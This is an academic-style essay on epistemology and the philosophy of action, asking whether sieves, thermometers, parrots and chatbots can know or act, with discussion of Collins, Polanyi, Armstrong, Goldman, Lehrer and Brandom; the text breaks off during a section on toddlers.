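# Whether Systems Without Minds Can Know or Act

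## What it means to know, to act and to have a mind

People readily say that the acid dissolved the zinc, that the plant turned to the light, that the dog knows its owner and that the chatbot knows the answer. If they mean this literally, they are saying that the acid and the plant did something and that the dog and the chatbot know something. Whether such claims are literally true is a question for epistemology, the study of knowledge, and the philosophy of action, the study of what separates the things an agent does from the things that happen to it or in it. Philosophers in both fields usually start from adult humans, who everyone agrees have minds. The difficult cases are things that have no mind, things that have very little of one, and things like the chatbot, where people disagree about whether there is a mind.

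The fact that people talk this way is weak evidence. Hannon's *Knowledge, Concept of* notes that "know" is among the ten most commonly used verbs in English, and people use such a common word loosely. Many would say that in 2016 they "knew" Hillary Clinton was going to win the US presidential election. She lost, so they did not know it, and most epistemologists treat the remark as exaggeration. People are also quick to see minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) describes a 1944 experiment in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed volunteers a film of moving geometric shapes. The volunteers could not help making up a story about what the shapes were trying to do to each other. Still, loose talk is sometimes true, so each of the four sentences needs to be examined separately.

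### Three ways to be without a mind

"Without a mind" can mean without consciousness, so that the system has no experiences, such as feeling a toothache. It can mean without beliefs and desires, which are inner states that represent how things are or how the system wants them to be, and that together produce its behaviour. It can also mean without concepts and reasons, so that the system cannot think of a man *as* an owner or of a metal *as* zinc, and cannot treat a consideration as a reason for a conclusion and draw the conclusion from it.

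Consciousness, belief, desire and reasoning do not always occur together. A woman in dreamless sleep has no experiences, yet she still believes that Vienna is in Austria and still wants to finish her degree. This shows that a belief can outlast a spell of unconsciousness, but not whether something that was never conscious could have beliefs. A newborn presumably feels hunger and pain long before it can reason from a premise to a conclusion. It may not even have desires in the full sense, since the philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, a more basic mechanism that need not represent anything, sometimes explains behaviour as well as a desire would.

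The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had a fox terrier pup, Tony, who got out into the road by putting his head under the latch of the garden gate, lifting it and waiting for the gate to swing open. Tony may have had a goal and understood how lifting the latch would achieve it, or he may just have come to associate the latch with the street and pushed at it without understanding how it worked. One can be quite sure that Tony felt things and still not know which explanation is right.

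The claim that mindless things cannot know anything can therefore be read in three ways, and each reading needs its own argument. Explaining how those arguments differ requires an account of knowledge.

### Knowing

The dog's case is the easiest, because "know" in "the dog knows its owner" takes a person as its object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, introductory courses distinguish knowledge by acquaintance, such as our knowledge of our mothers, friends and pets, from knowledge of facts and knowledge of how to do things. In ordinary usage, a dog that picks one man out of a crowd and treats him as it treats nobody else is acquainted with him, so the sentence is true. The dog may still not know *that* this man is its owner, because that would require some concept of owning.

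"The chatbot knows the answer" is about knowledge of a fact, or propositional knowledge. The traditional account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out, has three conditions. A subject S knows a proposition p if and only if

1. p is true;
2. S believes that p;
3. S holds this belief with justification.

Knowledge requires truth, so nobody knew that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, which she lost. It also requires full belief, which is close to being sure and stronger than a hunch. The belief must be justified, which excludes lucky guesses. If William flips a coin and feels certain for no reason that it will land tails, he does not know that it will, even if he turns out to be right. The belief must also be based on the justification. If Ingrid has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, but ignores it and believes the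 place is dangerous because a black cat crossed the street, she does not know that it is dangerous.

The three claims about mindless things relate to the conditions for knowledge in different ways. The claim that a thing without beliefs cannot know follows directly from the belief condition, so the only open question is whether the thing has beliefs. The conditions don't mention consciousness, so knowledge could require it only if justification does. Some philosophers hold that nothing justifies a belief unless the believer can find it by introspection, in which case a thing with no inner life would have no justification for anything. Others, the process reliabilists, hold that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs, which a process can do without consciousness. The claim that knowledge takes concepts and reasons also depends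 on justification, specifically on whether the believer must grasp what supports the belief. This claim is the hardest of the three to accept, because on a strict reading neither a baby nor a dog knows any fact.

Some philosophers dispute that knowledge requires belief. In 1966 Colin Radford described a man who takes a quiz on English history and says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. The man thinks he is guessing, but he gets most of the other answers right too, because he once learned them and never forgot. Radford concluded that the man knows the date without believing it, and a later survey found that many ordinary speakers react the same way. Opponents answer that he believes it tacitly, or else that he doesn't know it. If Radford is right, a lack of belief alone doesn't rule out knowledge. But his example is persuasive because the man is a person who once studied history, so it gives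 little support for saying that the chatbot knows things.

Some epistemologists accept a weak sense of "know" in which true belief is enough. For example, the natural way to find out how many students in a class know that Vienna is the capital of Austria is to count the ones who answer "Vienna", without checking their grounds. A chatbot passes this test easily, but the weak sense still requires belief. Counting answers works for students because a student who says "Vienna" nearly always believes it, but whether a chatbot believes what it says is in dispute.

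Even for people, meeting the three conditions is not enough for knowledge. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, imagined travellers on a hot day who think they see water. It is a mirage, but when they reach the spot they happen to find water under a rock. They had decent grounds for believing there was water there, but their belief was true only by luck. Edmund Gettier made cases of this type famous in 1963, and no repair of the account has won wide acceptance since. When any system produces a right answer, we therefore have to ask how the answer came to be right before we can say the system knows it.

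In 1949, Gilbert Ryle made famous the contrast between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. For example, a learner watches a swimmer while her instructor tells her, truly, that this is a way in which she could swim too. She believes him and now knows a fact about how to swim, but she may still drown if somebody throws her into the pool. Ryle's opponents, the intellectualists, reply that know-how is still knowledge of facts, but grasped in a practical way that the learner lacks. The dispute matters for things without minds because know-how requires belief if the intellectualists are right, whereas if Ryle is right, a thing with no beliefs could conceivably know how to do something without knowing any facts.

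### Acting

The standard theory of action also starts with mental states. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents it, a movement is an intentional action when the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions make sense of it from the agent's point of view and cause it in the right way. Unintentional actions derive from intentional ones. If a woman turns on a light on purpose and thereby alerts a burglar she didn't know about, alerting him is also something she did. On this theory, the acid did not act on the zinc in the sense that the woman acted.

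Hyman, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, thinks this leaves out most of the action in the world. He holds that to act is to cause a change. The agent is whatever causes the change, and the patient is whatever undergoes it. When Paul melts butter in a pan, Paul is the agent and the butter is the patient. One thing can fill both roles, as a boxer does when he lands one punch and takes another.

Hyman rejects the objection that we speak of acid and wasps as agents only figuratively. If the meaning of "build" included the idea of thought, the word would have to mean one thing in "Paul built a shed" and another in "The wasps built a nest", and it doesn't. We assume that Paul knew what he was doing because of what we know about people. In the same way, we assume that the Pope was wearing clothes when he walked across St Peter's Square, though clothing is not part of the meaning of "walked". Some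 verbs, such as "murder", do include thought or intention in their meaning, so a shark can kill a swimmer but cannot murder him.

"Dissolve" belongs with "kill", but philosophers have still disputed whether acid can be an agent. Richard Taylor argued in 1966 that it cannot, because it makes no sense to say that it is *up to* the acid whether it dissolves a lump of zinc. Alvarez and Hyman reply in *Agents and their Actions* (1998) that this does not follow. The acid cannot choose whether to use its power to dissolve zinc, but on their view, having the power and using it is enough to make it an agent. The man who drops the zinc in is a different sort of agent, because he can choose what to do and can do so for a reason.

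The zinc also changes the acid, since the reaction uses up acid and gives off hydrogen. Some philosophers conclude from such mutual effects that causal interactions are symmetrical, with no principled way to say which thing is the agent. *In Defense of the Agent and Patient Distinction* draws on chemistry and molecular biology to argue that one widespread type of interaction does have an asymmetrical result. But even if the symmetrical view were correct, the acid would still have dissolved the zinc, and the zinc would also have acted on the acid.

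The plant is a harder case than the acid. "Turn", like "move", can describe something one does to a thing or something a thing merely undergoes. Alvarez and Hyman warn against confusing the two, since a man's toes can wiggle without his wiggling them. In "The plant turned to the light", the verb has no object. Read strictly, the sentence means only that the plant's position changed, whatever the cause, in the same sense that a weathervane turns to the wind. So the sentence is true, but that doesn't show that the plant did anything.

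Alvarez and Hyman seem to be right about the meaning of the word "act". But soap, wind and falling boulders all act in their sense, so showing that a chatbot does too would not answer the question people have in mind when they wonder whether it acts.

### Demanding and lax criteria

Every criterion for knowing or acting risks being too demanding or too lax. A criterion that requires full-blown beliefs, concepts and reasoning excludes creatures that most people would count. Donald Davidson, whose work underlies the standard theory, held that only creatures with language have beliefs in the relevant sense, which implies that a baby reaching for a toy is not acting intentionally. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who begin from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms. If the criterion is so lax that any reliably correct response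 is knowledge and any causing of change is action, it includes even a sieve, which reliably lets small stones through and holds large ones back.

The more demanding accounts are easier to satisfy if the standard for having beliefs is low. Daniel Dennett proposed that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and desires to a thing when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. By that test, nothing obvious prevents a chatbot from having them. Most defenders of the standard theory, however, hold that the thing must really have inner states with the right content, and philosophers have not agreed on what that takes.

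Another response is to allow several kinds of agency. The standard theory then covers only intentional agency, while dogs, babies and perhaps bacteria have something more basic. This is sensible, and it means the counterexamples no longer refute the standard theory, but it is incomplete without an account of what the most basic agents have that acid lacks.

Choosing a strict criterion to be safe doesn't solve the problem either. Scientists who study animal minds have tended to think it worse to credit an animal with too much than with too little. The primatologist Frans de Waal is just as worried by the refusal to consider that animals might share human characteristics, which he calls "anthropodenial". Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss argue that wrongly denying an animal a capacity is just as inaccurate as wrongly granting it one. If so, a criterion that excludes the baby is as flawed as one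 that includes the sieve.

A criterion between these extremes has to specify what would count as the system's *own* mistake. Beliefs can be false and attempts can fail, so a notion of knowledge or action that left no room for error would lose most of its point. If the mesh of the sieve tears and a large stone drops through, this is a failure only relative to the builder's wish for gravel of one size, since the sieve still lets through whatever fits. If the dog runs up to a stranger wearing its owner's coat, sniffs him and backs away, it has mistaken him for its owner and then corrected itself. This error can be described without mentioning what anybody wanted the dog for.

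A defender of the demanding end will object that only a believer can be mistaken, so this requirement reintroduces beliefs. That may be true, but it isn't obvious. A heart that beats irregularly falls short of a standard that no user set, because the animal will die if the irregular beating continues. Most people would call this a malfunction but hesitate to call it a mistake, and the standard seems to belong more to the whole animal than to the heart. Still, the standard doesn't depend on thought. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, in their 2009 definition of minimal agency, require an agent to do something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. They find such a goal in an organism's staying alive, even when the organism has no mental picture of that goal.

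If the chatbot says Lyon is the capital of France, its answer is false and fails the standards of the person who asked and the company that built it. The torn sieve also failed its builder's standards. Calling the answer the chatbot's own mistake, as the greeting was the dog's own mistake, would require a standard that does not come from the people who use the chatbot.

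## The sieve: whether sorting stones shows tacit knowledge

Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but hardly anyone can say how. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, used this example in the 1960s to support his best-known claim, that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is what we know but cannot tell. Thornton (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that the claim is less clear than it sounds. It might mean that nobody could ever say how they recognise a face, or only that nobody can say all of it at once.

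Polanyi mostly wrote about tacit *knowing*, because the process interested him more than the result. In the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), the philosopher Charles Lowney describes it as a movement from clues to a whole. Someone who recognises a face attends to the whole face, relying on many small features without attending to them. If she examines the features one by one, they stop working as clues. Polanyi therefore thought that some of what we know would stay tacit however much we put into words.

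A process like this doesn't need language, and Polanyi credited animals and infants with tacit powers too. Héder and Paksi's *Non-Human Knowledge According to Michael Polanyi* argues that, for Polanyi, animals' tacit knowledge underlies and supports humans' explicit knowledge. On that reading, a dog that picks its owner out of a crowd is doing roughly what we do. A sieve isn't doing this when it sorts stones, because it has no clues to rely on and no whole to attend to.

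### Strings and three kinds of tacit knowledge

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge sound more mysterious than it is. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he observes that for nearly the whole history of the universe, things have gone on quite well without anybody telling anybody anything. Since telling is the unusual part, he asks what it takes to make knowledge explicit, and then classifies tacit knowledge by the obstacles to doing so.

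Collins starts from "strings", bits of matter with a pattern on them, such as ink on a page or sound waves in the air. Words like "symbol" already suggest meaning, and an account of explicit knowledge that assumed meaning would risk being circular. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, he adds that every physical object is a string unless it is completely featureless or completely random. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can pass on through strings in the right circumstances. They can give a longer explanation, translate one string into another (as when they decode a cipher), build a machine that does the job, or explain scientifically how the job gets done.

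Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what you need to be told. Stephen Henry, a physician who reviewed the book in *Tradition & Discovery*, gives the example of a doctor who is running late and fails to notice that his patient is annoyed, though she could have told him. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, objects that this isn't tacit knowledge, because whoever has it could state it and whoever lacks it is merely ignorant.

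Somatic tacit knowledge is tacit because of the way human bodies and brains work. Riding a bicycle is the standard example. Collins thinks science can in principle make this kind of knowledge explicit as well, by explaining the skill or building a machine that has it.

Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society. People know how close they may walk to a stranger without seeming rude, but the distance varies from place to place and nobody has a rule for it. A patient in a study by Henry was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than her previous one, a judgement that requires a sense of what counts as kindness in a doctor. Collins doubts that anyone can make this kind of knowledge explicit, at least "as far as we can foresee".

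The division corresponds to an earlier one between kinds of action, which Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch drew in *The Shape of Actions* (1998). People perform a *mimeomorphic* action, such as a soldier's salute, by repeating the same behaviour, so a machine that copies the behaviour can replace them. A *polimorphic* action requires different behaviour in different social settings. Greeting a colleague may call for a nod, a handshake or a joke, and a joke that suits a wedding may be wrong at a funeral. Copying what somebody did last time is therefore not enough, and Collins thinks that only people who share a society's collective tacit knowledge can perform these actions.

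### Two claims about sieves

On this account, human bodily skill is nothing special. Apart from our ability to choose what to do and how to do it, Collins writes in a passage Thornton quotes, "We are just like complicated cats, dogs, trees, and sieves." Each does some things better than we do. Cats are better at hunting small animals, and sieves are generally better at sorting stones.

Yet in the same book Collins denies that cats, dogs, trees and sieves know anything. He argues that the idea of tacit knowledge makes sense only in contrast with explicit knowledge. Since a cat or a sieve has no explicit knowledge, we shouldn't say that it has tacit knowledge either.

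This argument needs more support than Collins gives it. Darkness also makes sense only in contrast with light, but a cave that no light could ever reach is still dark. We don't call a stone mute, though, because "mute" applies only to things that might have spoken. Collins treats "tacit" like "mute", while Polanyi treats it more like "dark", so that an animal can know things tacitly even if it can't know anything explicitly. The contrast between "tacit" and "explicit" doesn't settle who is right. It also does little to show that the sieve has tacit knowledge, since something has to be knowledge before it can be tacit knowledge.

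### The bicycle

A cyclist who is leaning slightly to the left has to steer left to stay up. According to Polanyi's formula, the radius of her turn should be proportional to the square of her speed and inversely proportional to the angle of her lean.

Elementary mechanics gives the exact version. Gravity tends to tip a leaning bicycle further over, with an effect proportional to g sin α, where α is the lean from the vertical and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Seen from the saddle, the centrifugal force of the turn tends to push the bicycle upright, with an effect proportional to (v²/r) cos α, where v is the speed and r is the radius. The two effects cancel when

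r = v² / (g tan α)

The rider's weight and height drop out. For small angles tan α is very nearly proportional to α, so this agrees with Polanyi.

At an ordinary speed of 5 metres per second (18 km/h) and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius of the turn is 25 / (9.81 × 0.0875), or about 29 metres. If the lean increases to 6 degrees, the rider has to tighten the turn to about 24 metres. If she halves her speed at the original 5 degrees, the radius falls to about 7 metres. She makes corrections like these all the time. No rider makes them by working out the formula, though a robot with faster reactions might. Collins concluded in a *New Scientist* article that this aspect of riding is "not quite so tacit after all".

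It is hard to see how a robot in a laboratory could make the knowledge of a woman on a road any less tacit. She couldn't say how she balanced before the engineers switched it on, and she still can't. Thornton calls this supposed effect a kind of "action at a distance". Similarly, a sieve sorts stones because some of them fit through its holes, so we learn nothing from it about how someone who sorts gravel by eye judges size. Yet if building a machine that does a job were enough to make the knowledge explicit, the inventor of the sieve would have made this worker's knowledge explicit.

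Collins can fairly say the robot would show that a system can balance by following explicit rules. He also thinks our inability to ride that way is an accident of our bodies, and mentions cycling on the Moon in support. Gravity there is about a sixth as strong, so a leaning bicycle would take roughly two and a half times as long to topple, giving the rider more time to consult a rule. Even so, the robot would not show that human riders follow the rule without noticing. Turner (2014), in *Introduction*, takes Collins to accept this. Machines can do what somatic tacit knowledge does for us, but in a different way, and the fact that one thing can replace another doesn't show that they work the same way.

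"Tacit" has two senses here. The robot counts against calling the skill tacit if the word means that nobody could ever put the skill into rules, but it is irrelevant if the word means that the rider herself can't say what she is doing. The second sense is the one that bears on whether the rider's own knowledge is tacit, because Polanyi's slogan is about what the knower can tell. A physicist who has memorized the formula still has to learn to ride, and once she can, she doesn't ride by the formula.

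### Describing a task and describing what someone knows

Thornton thinks the problem with the bicycle example recurs throughout the book. He argues that Collins sets out to describe knowledge but ends up describing the tasks that people know how to do.

His clearest example is typing. A skilled typist, a beginner and a robot might copy out the same page. The skilled typist finds the keys without thinking about where they are, while the beginner has to look for them. The robot has no mind and just runs a process. The skilled typist could naturally be described as having tacit knowledge of the keyboard, the beginner as having explicit knowledge and the robot as having none. Collins knows that skilled typists slow down when they consciously follow the rules they first learned, but he says this bears only on how humans work, not on "the way knowledge works".

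Thornton's objection seems right. A description that fits all three typists equally well describes typing, not what the skilled typist knows and the robot doesn't. A person can know how to type, but typing is not itself a piece of knowledge.

An older example of Collins's has a similar problem. It comes from his study of how scientists learned to build a new design of laser, the TEA laser. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build one. American laboratories had already succeeded and written instructions were available, but the only scientists who succeeded had also talked to people who had done it. The inductance of a wire called the top lead mattered, so the wire had to be short. In the early days the scientists did not necessarily know this, but their lasers had short top leads because they copied existing lasers that happened to have them.

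Collins presents this as a case of people not knowing how much they know. Thornton replies that nobody seems to have known anything about the lead. The copying passed on short leads much as a sieve passes small stones. If a laboratory had copied a laser with a long lead, it would have copied the long lead just as faithfully, and when the laser failed nobody would have known where to look. The scientists did know that it was wise to stick closely to a design that worked, and some of them learned how to build a TEA laser. But it doesn't follow that they knew, even tacitly, every fact on which their success depended.

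Both examples reflect a dilemma that Thornton thinks any account of tacit knowledge has to face. The account has to describe something that is both tacit and knowledge. If we stress that it can't be put into words, we may be left with nothing that anyone could be said to know, but if we spell out what the person knows, we seem to have made it explicit. The case of the laser scientists fails to meet the requirement of knowledge, because nobody knew the part that nobody could state.

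The cyclist can't state what she knows, but she can show it, and she can see when a learner is getting it wrong and take hold of the handlebars. So she does know something, and she can recognise a right and a wrong way of doing it. A sieve has no such knowledge, since it can't tell a good sort from a bad one.

### Whether the two claims are consistent

The claim that our bodily skills are like the workings of a sieve does not contradict the claim that a sieve knows nothing. A perfect forgery can match a genuine banknote in paper and ink without being money, because being money depends on where the note came from as well as on what it is made of. In the same way, a person and a sieve might go through similar processes while only the person knew anything. The contradiction appears when we add what Collins has said about the meaning of "knowledge". Consider three statements:

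1. Whatever can do a thing knows how to do it.
2. A sieve can sort stones.
3. A sieve knows nothing.

They can't all be true, and Collins has said something close to each of them. The source for the first is an email that Thornton printed on his blog, in *Postscript to: Not a review of Collins' Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Collins wrote that he implicitly defines knowledge as what you have when you can do something and don't have when you can't. He accepted that this definition doesn't distinguish between humans, cats, trees and sieves, and added that he even treats sieves as having the "knowledge" to sort stones.

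Thornton explains this as a deliberate strategy, in which Collins starts with a notion of knowledge so thin that a sieve has it, so that he can argue for the difference between humans and everything else instead of assuming it. He makes that argument near the end of the book, using collective tacit knowledge. He calls the result "Social Cartesianism" because it separates humans from the rest of nature as sharply as Descartes did, but by their social life instead of their souls. The quotation marks around the sieve's "knowledge" fit this reading. The first statement would then be provisional, and Collins could drop it once he had a better definition.

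But Collins still treats ability as enough for knowledge in his own case, though not for animals or machines. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, published after the book, he writes that if he can ride a bike then he knows how to ride a bike, whether or not he knows how he does it. He says animals and machines can do things too, but we shouldn't speak of them as having knowledge, because they don't share our social and intentional life.

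A circus bear can ride a bicycle. When the bear starts to lean, it has to steer into the lean as Collins does, and the same mechanics governs both. Collins also has a language and a place in a society, but neither keeps him upright. The banknote's origin matters because people accept a note based on who issued it. We would need a similar explanation of why sharing in human social life makes Collins's balancing knowledge while the bear's is mere mechanism.

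He could answer that riding a bicycle involves more than balancing. A cyclist has to give way, read other people's intentions and judge when it is acceptable to ride on the pavement, and Collins stresses that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together. This is true, but it only shows that the social parts of cycling are knowledge, and the cyclist's balancing still has the same status as the bear's.

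Collins's later reply, *Knowledge and what it says on the tin* (2016), makes the difficulty more obvious. It compares knowledge to paint in different tins. The tins are societies, and people take on the colour of whichever ones they have been dipped in. On this view, the knowledge is in the tin, but only humans are knowers. The comparison suits his example of two grandchildren growing up in England, who will learn English without meaning to, but it suits balancing much less well. Taber points out that other people can give a learner encouragement and general advice, but that she learns to stay upright mainly by falling off and finding out what works. Even for language, the comparison is open to dispute. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* argues that Collins's case for putting knowledge in the collective shares the difficulties of an older philosophical tradition, which confused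 claims about what is logically necessary with factual claims about groups.

Collins says that we should study knowledge as "stuff" and not as human experience, but also that humans are the only knowers, and he admits that something there is "not quite squared-away". He comes close to what is probably the most consistent version of his view when he says in the book that "mechanism" is a better word than "tacit knowledge" for most of what goes on without being explicit. On that version, a sieve doesn't know how to sort stones, and a cyclist doesn't, strictly speaking, know how to balance. This makes the two claims about sieves consistent, but it contradicts his own remark about riding a bike, and few people would accept it.

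It also leaves collective tacit knowledge as the only thing that separates us from the sieve, and that distinction is already in doubt. Lowney (2026), in *Rise of the Machine*, recalls Collins's argument that computers would never drive cars through traffic to a destination, because doing so takes social knowledge that no algorithm could capture. Driverless taxis now do it every day. Either driving in traffic never needed collective tacit knowledge, or machines can do at least some of what that knowledge does for us. Collins did say that his book contained no prophecies, and he might add that the cars get through traffic without understanding it. But then he can no longer cite the failure of machines as evidence that people have something machines lack.

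There may be a simpler way to separate the cyclist from the sieve, without appealing to society. Collins says that a heavy stone used to prop open a door has "learned" to prop the door. Taber objects that learning has to change what the learner can do, and the stone could have held the door just as well before anybody picked it up. Likewise, the sieve sorts no better on its thousandth load than on its first. The cyclist and the bear both had to learn, and each can now do something it couldn't do before.

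But learning can't be the whole answer for Taber, because he thinks it reasonable to say that a tree has the knowledge to grow and a bacterium the knowledge to survive. A tree doesn't learn to grow by practising. He locates its knowledge in its structure, which enables it to function without awareness, but a sieve also has a structure, and its mesh enables it to sort. If there is a difference, it is probably that a tree will die if it grows badly enough, whereas a mesh of the wrong size is a problem only for the builder.

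## The thermometer and the parrot: when a reliable response counts as knowledge

A thermometer's reading is right or wrong about the temperature, whereas a sieve only holds back a stone or lets it through, and neither result is true or false. A good thermometer is right nearly every time, more often than most people are when they guess the temperature of a room. If knowing means being right without relying on luck, there is a much stronger case that a thermometer knows something than that a sieve does.

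### Armstrong and Goldman

A woman who sees that it is raining doesn't infer this from her other beliefs. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge*, Armstrong (1973) wanted to explain why a belief like hers is knowledge and not merely true, and he used a thermometer as his model. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is wrong on most days, and its wrong readings are like false beliefs. On a day when it happens to be 20 degrees, its correct reading is like a lucky guess. But when a working thermometer reads 20 degrees, the laws of nature ensure that the temperature is 20 degrees, and Armstrong compares this reading to knowledge.

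In his full account a law takes the place of justification. Suppose the woman believes, without inferring it, that some thing c has the property J. Her belief is knowledge if and only if

1. c is J;
2. she believes that c is J;
3. she is in some condition H such that, by a law of nature, anyone in H who believes a thing to be J is right about it.

H might include working eyes and a clean window. For the thermometer, the equivalent would be an unbroken column of mercury and a bulb out of the sun. Armstrong has to restrict what H can be, because a condition described in enough detail would occur only once, and then any lucky guess would fall under a "law". The woman doesn't need to know that she is in H. Philosophers call such theories externalist because what turns a true belief into knowledge can be something the believer is unaware of. Armstrong introduced the term in the same book.

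Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, came to a similar view after giving up his earlier view that knowledge requires a causal connection between the belief and the fact. He now required a reliable mechanism. Roughly, it has to produce true beliefs in the actual situation, and it must not be one that would produce false beliefs in a relevant alternative situation. In his best-known example, a man looks at a barn and correctly believes that it is a barn. Unknown to him, the district is full of painted fronts that look just like barns. The real barn causes his belief in the normal way, but he would have believed the same thing in front of a fake, so he doesn't know that it is a barn.

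On neither theory does the thermometer know anything, because both are about beliefs. For Armstrong, a belief about a particular matter is a structure in the believer's mind that represents, or "maps", reality. The height of the mercury maps the temperature in a sense too, but the thermometer has no mind and doesn't use the map to find its way about. (A thermostat does act on its reading, so it is a harder case.)

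This excludes the thermometer, but only by requiring belief. These theories were meant to explain the difference between knowing and being right by luck, and on that point a good thermometer resembles the woman at the window and does better than the man among the fake barns. John McDowell once remarked scornfully that if knowledge has nothing to do with reasons, there is no principled ground for leaving thermometers out. Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, defends the remark. A reliabilist can reply that belief is the principled ground, but then he needs an account of belief that a dog satisfies and a thermometer doesn't, and reliability can't provide one.

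There may be no plain fact about whether a mechanism is reliable. Brandom, in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, imagines a man looking at the one real barn in a county with 999 fakes. Within the county, he is hopeless at spotting barns. If the other 99 counties in the state have only real barns, he is quite reliable across the state. If barns in the rest of the country are mostly fake, he is unreliable across the country. And if we count only this one look at this one barn, he is right every time. Brandom argues that nothing in the world picks out the correct area. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, replies that the problem does not undermine an account that defines knowledge as tracking the truth, and tracking in terms of conditional probabilities. Roughly, the man should be likely to believe there is a barn if there is one, and unlikely to if there isn't. A thermometer's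 maker settles where it should be reliable by printing a range on the case, but nobody has specified a range for the man.

### A thermometer inside a man

In Keith Lehrer's best-known objection to reliabilism, a surgeon implants a tiny device, the tempucomp, in the head of a man called Mr Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp, who knows nothing about the device, correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees and accepts the thought without checking a thermometer. Lehrer says that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know that it is correct, and so doesn't know the temperature.

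Truetemp has beliefs, so he can't be denied knowledge for lacking them. If Lehrer is right, a true belief from a reliable process isn't enough for knowledge, and the believer also needs some grasp of why he is likely to be right. As Mattey (2002) explains in *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7*, Lehrer considers externalist theories serious rivals to his own but thinks they all share certain difficulties. Truetemp vividly illustrates one of these difficulties.

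Alvin Plantinga, whose own theory the case also threatened, blamed Truetemp's other beliefs for his failure to know the temperature. In a reply quoted in *Plantinga's Curious Reply to Lehrer's "Truetemp" Counterexample* (exapologist, 2010), he points out that Truetemp presumably thinks he is built like other people, and that none of them can do this. Everyone he meets also scoffs at the idea that he can. These facts are a "defeater", a reason for him to distrust his own thoughts about the temperature. Oddly, this means a dog with the same implant might know the temperature when Truetemp doesn't, because the dog has no opinion about what dogs can do. This is plausible because a woman who has been wrongly convinced that her eyes are failing may likewise be in a worse position than her small son to know that it is raining.

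*Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties* questions the case itself, using studies of real people who acquired new perceptual faculties. They needed a long and difficult period of adaptation, during which their neural circuitry reorganised and they learned new skills. Truetemp's designers would have had to supply all of this, and according to the paper, readers who realise it stop finding his beliefs unjustified. This is a good reply, but it changes the case by turning Truetemp from a man with a thermometer in his head into a man with an extra sense. The original version was probably persuasive because the thought "104 degrees" came from nowhere and was unconnected to anything else in his mind.

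### Giving and asking for reasons

Wilfrid Sellars made connections of this sort essential to knowledge. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) he claimed that when we call a state knowledge, we place it in "the logical space of reasons" rather than describe it. In that space, people justify what they say and ask others to do the same. Similarly, a lawyer who calls a signature valid is judging its legal standing rather than describing the ink.

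In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom distinguishes two abilities in Sellars's account of observation. An observer must respond reliably to what is in front of her, and her response must also be a move in a "game of giving and asking for reasons". Brandom illustrates the difference with three cases of reliable response. Iron rusts in the wet and not in the dry, so in a thin sense it sorts its surroundings into two kinds. A trainer can teach a parrot to squawk "That's red" at red things, and an ordinary human observer says the same words in the same circumstances.

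Unlike the parrot, the observer grasps what follows from her words and what they follow from. Brandom gives examples in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*: if a thing is scarlet then it is red, if it is red then it is coloured, and if it is red all over then it isn't green. The observer can make these inferences even if she has never put them into words. The parrot can't, so "red" means nothing to it. On Brandom's view, it therefore has no *belief* that the thing is red, and so no belief that could count as knowledge.

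In *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, Brandom (2008) puts a person in the parrot's position. Somebody gives you a wand that lights up whenever you point it at something "grivey". You find that cats and doorknobs are grivey, while dogs and microphones are not. You could soon sort everything in a house without a mistake and still not know what you had found out about any of it. Coloured stickers on boxes in an attic are just as uninformative until you learn that red means "throw away". A red sticker is then informative because you can infer from it that the box should be thrown away.

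Observers who can reason can also distrust their own responses. Sellars imagined John, who works in a tie shop and knows his colours in daylight. When the shop gets electric lighting, he keeps calling ties green that turn out to be blue outside. He learns to say only that a tie *looks* green. A thermometer in direct sunlight is also unreliable, but it keeps reading too high until somebody moves it into the shade.

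Brandom accepts more of reliabilism than Lehrer does. He describes an expert who can tell Toltec from Aztec potsherds at a glance. She doesn't trust this ability and always checks with a microscope, but her colleagues have noticed that her first impressions are nearly always right. Brandom thinks they can reasonably say that she knew a piece was Toltec before she checked. By the same reasoning, he should probably allow that Truetemp knows the temperature. But he denies that all of anyone's beliefs could be like this. If the members of a community never gave reasons for anything, they might be excellent measuring instruments, but they couldn't tell a reliable report from an unreliable one, and Brandom sees no ground for calling their inner states beliefs. The expert and Truetemp can have a belief without reasons only because they have many other beliefs with reasons.

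### Toddlers, dogs and a real parrot

Brandom himself applies his test to children. He imagines a twenty-month-old boy who walks into the living room and announces that the house is on fire. If his seven-year-old sister made the same announcement, she would know that smoke in the kitchen would be evidence for it and that the family ought to get out. The boy knows none of this, so Brandom says the boy isn't claiming that the house is on fire.

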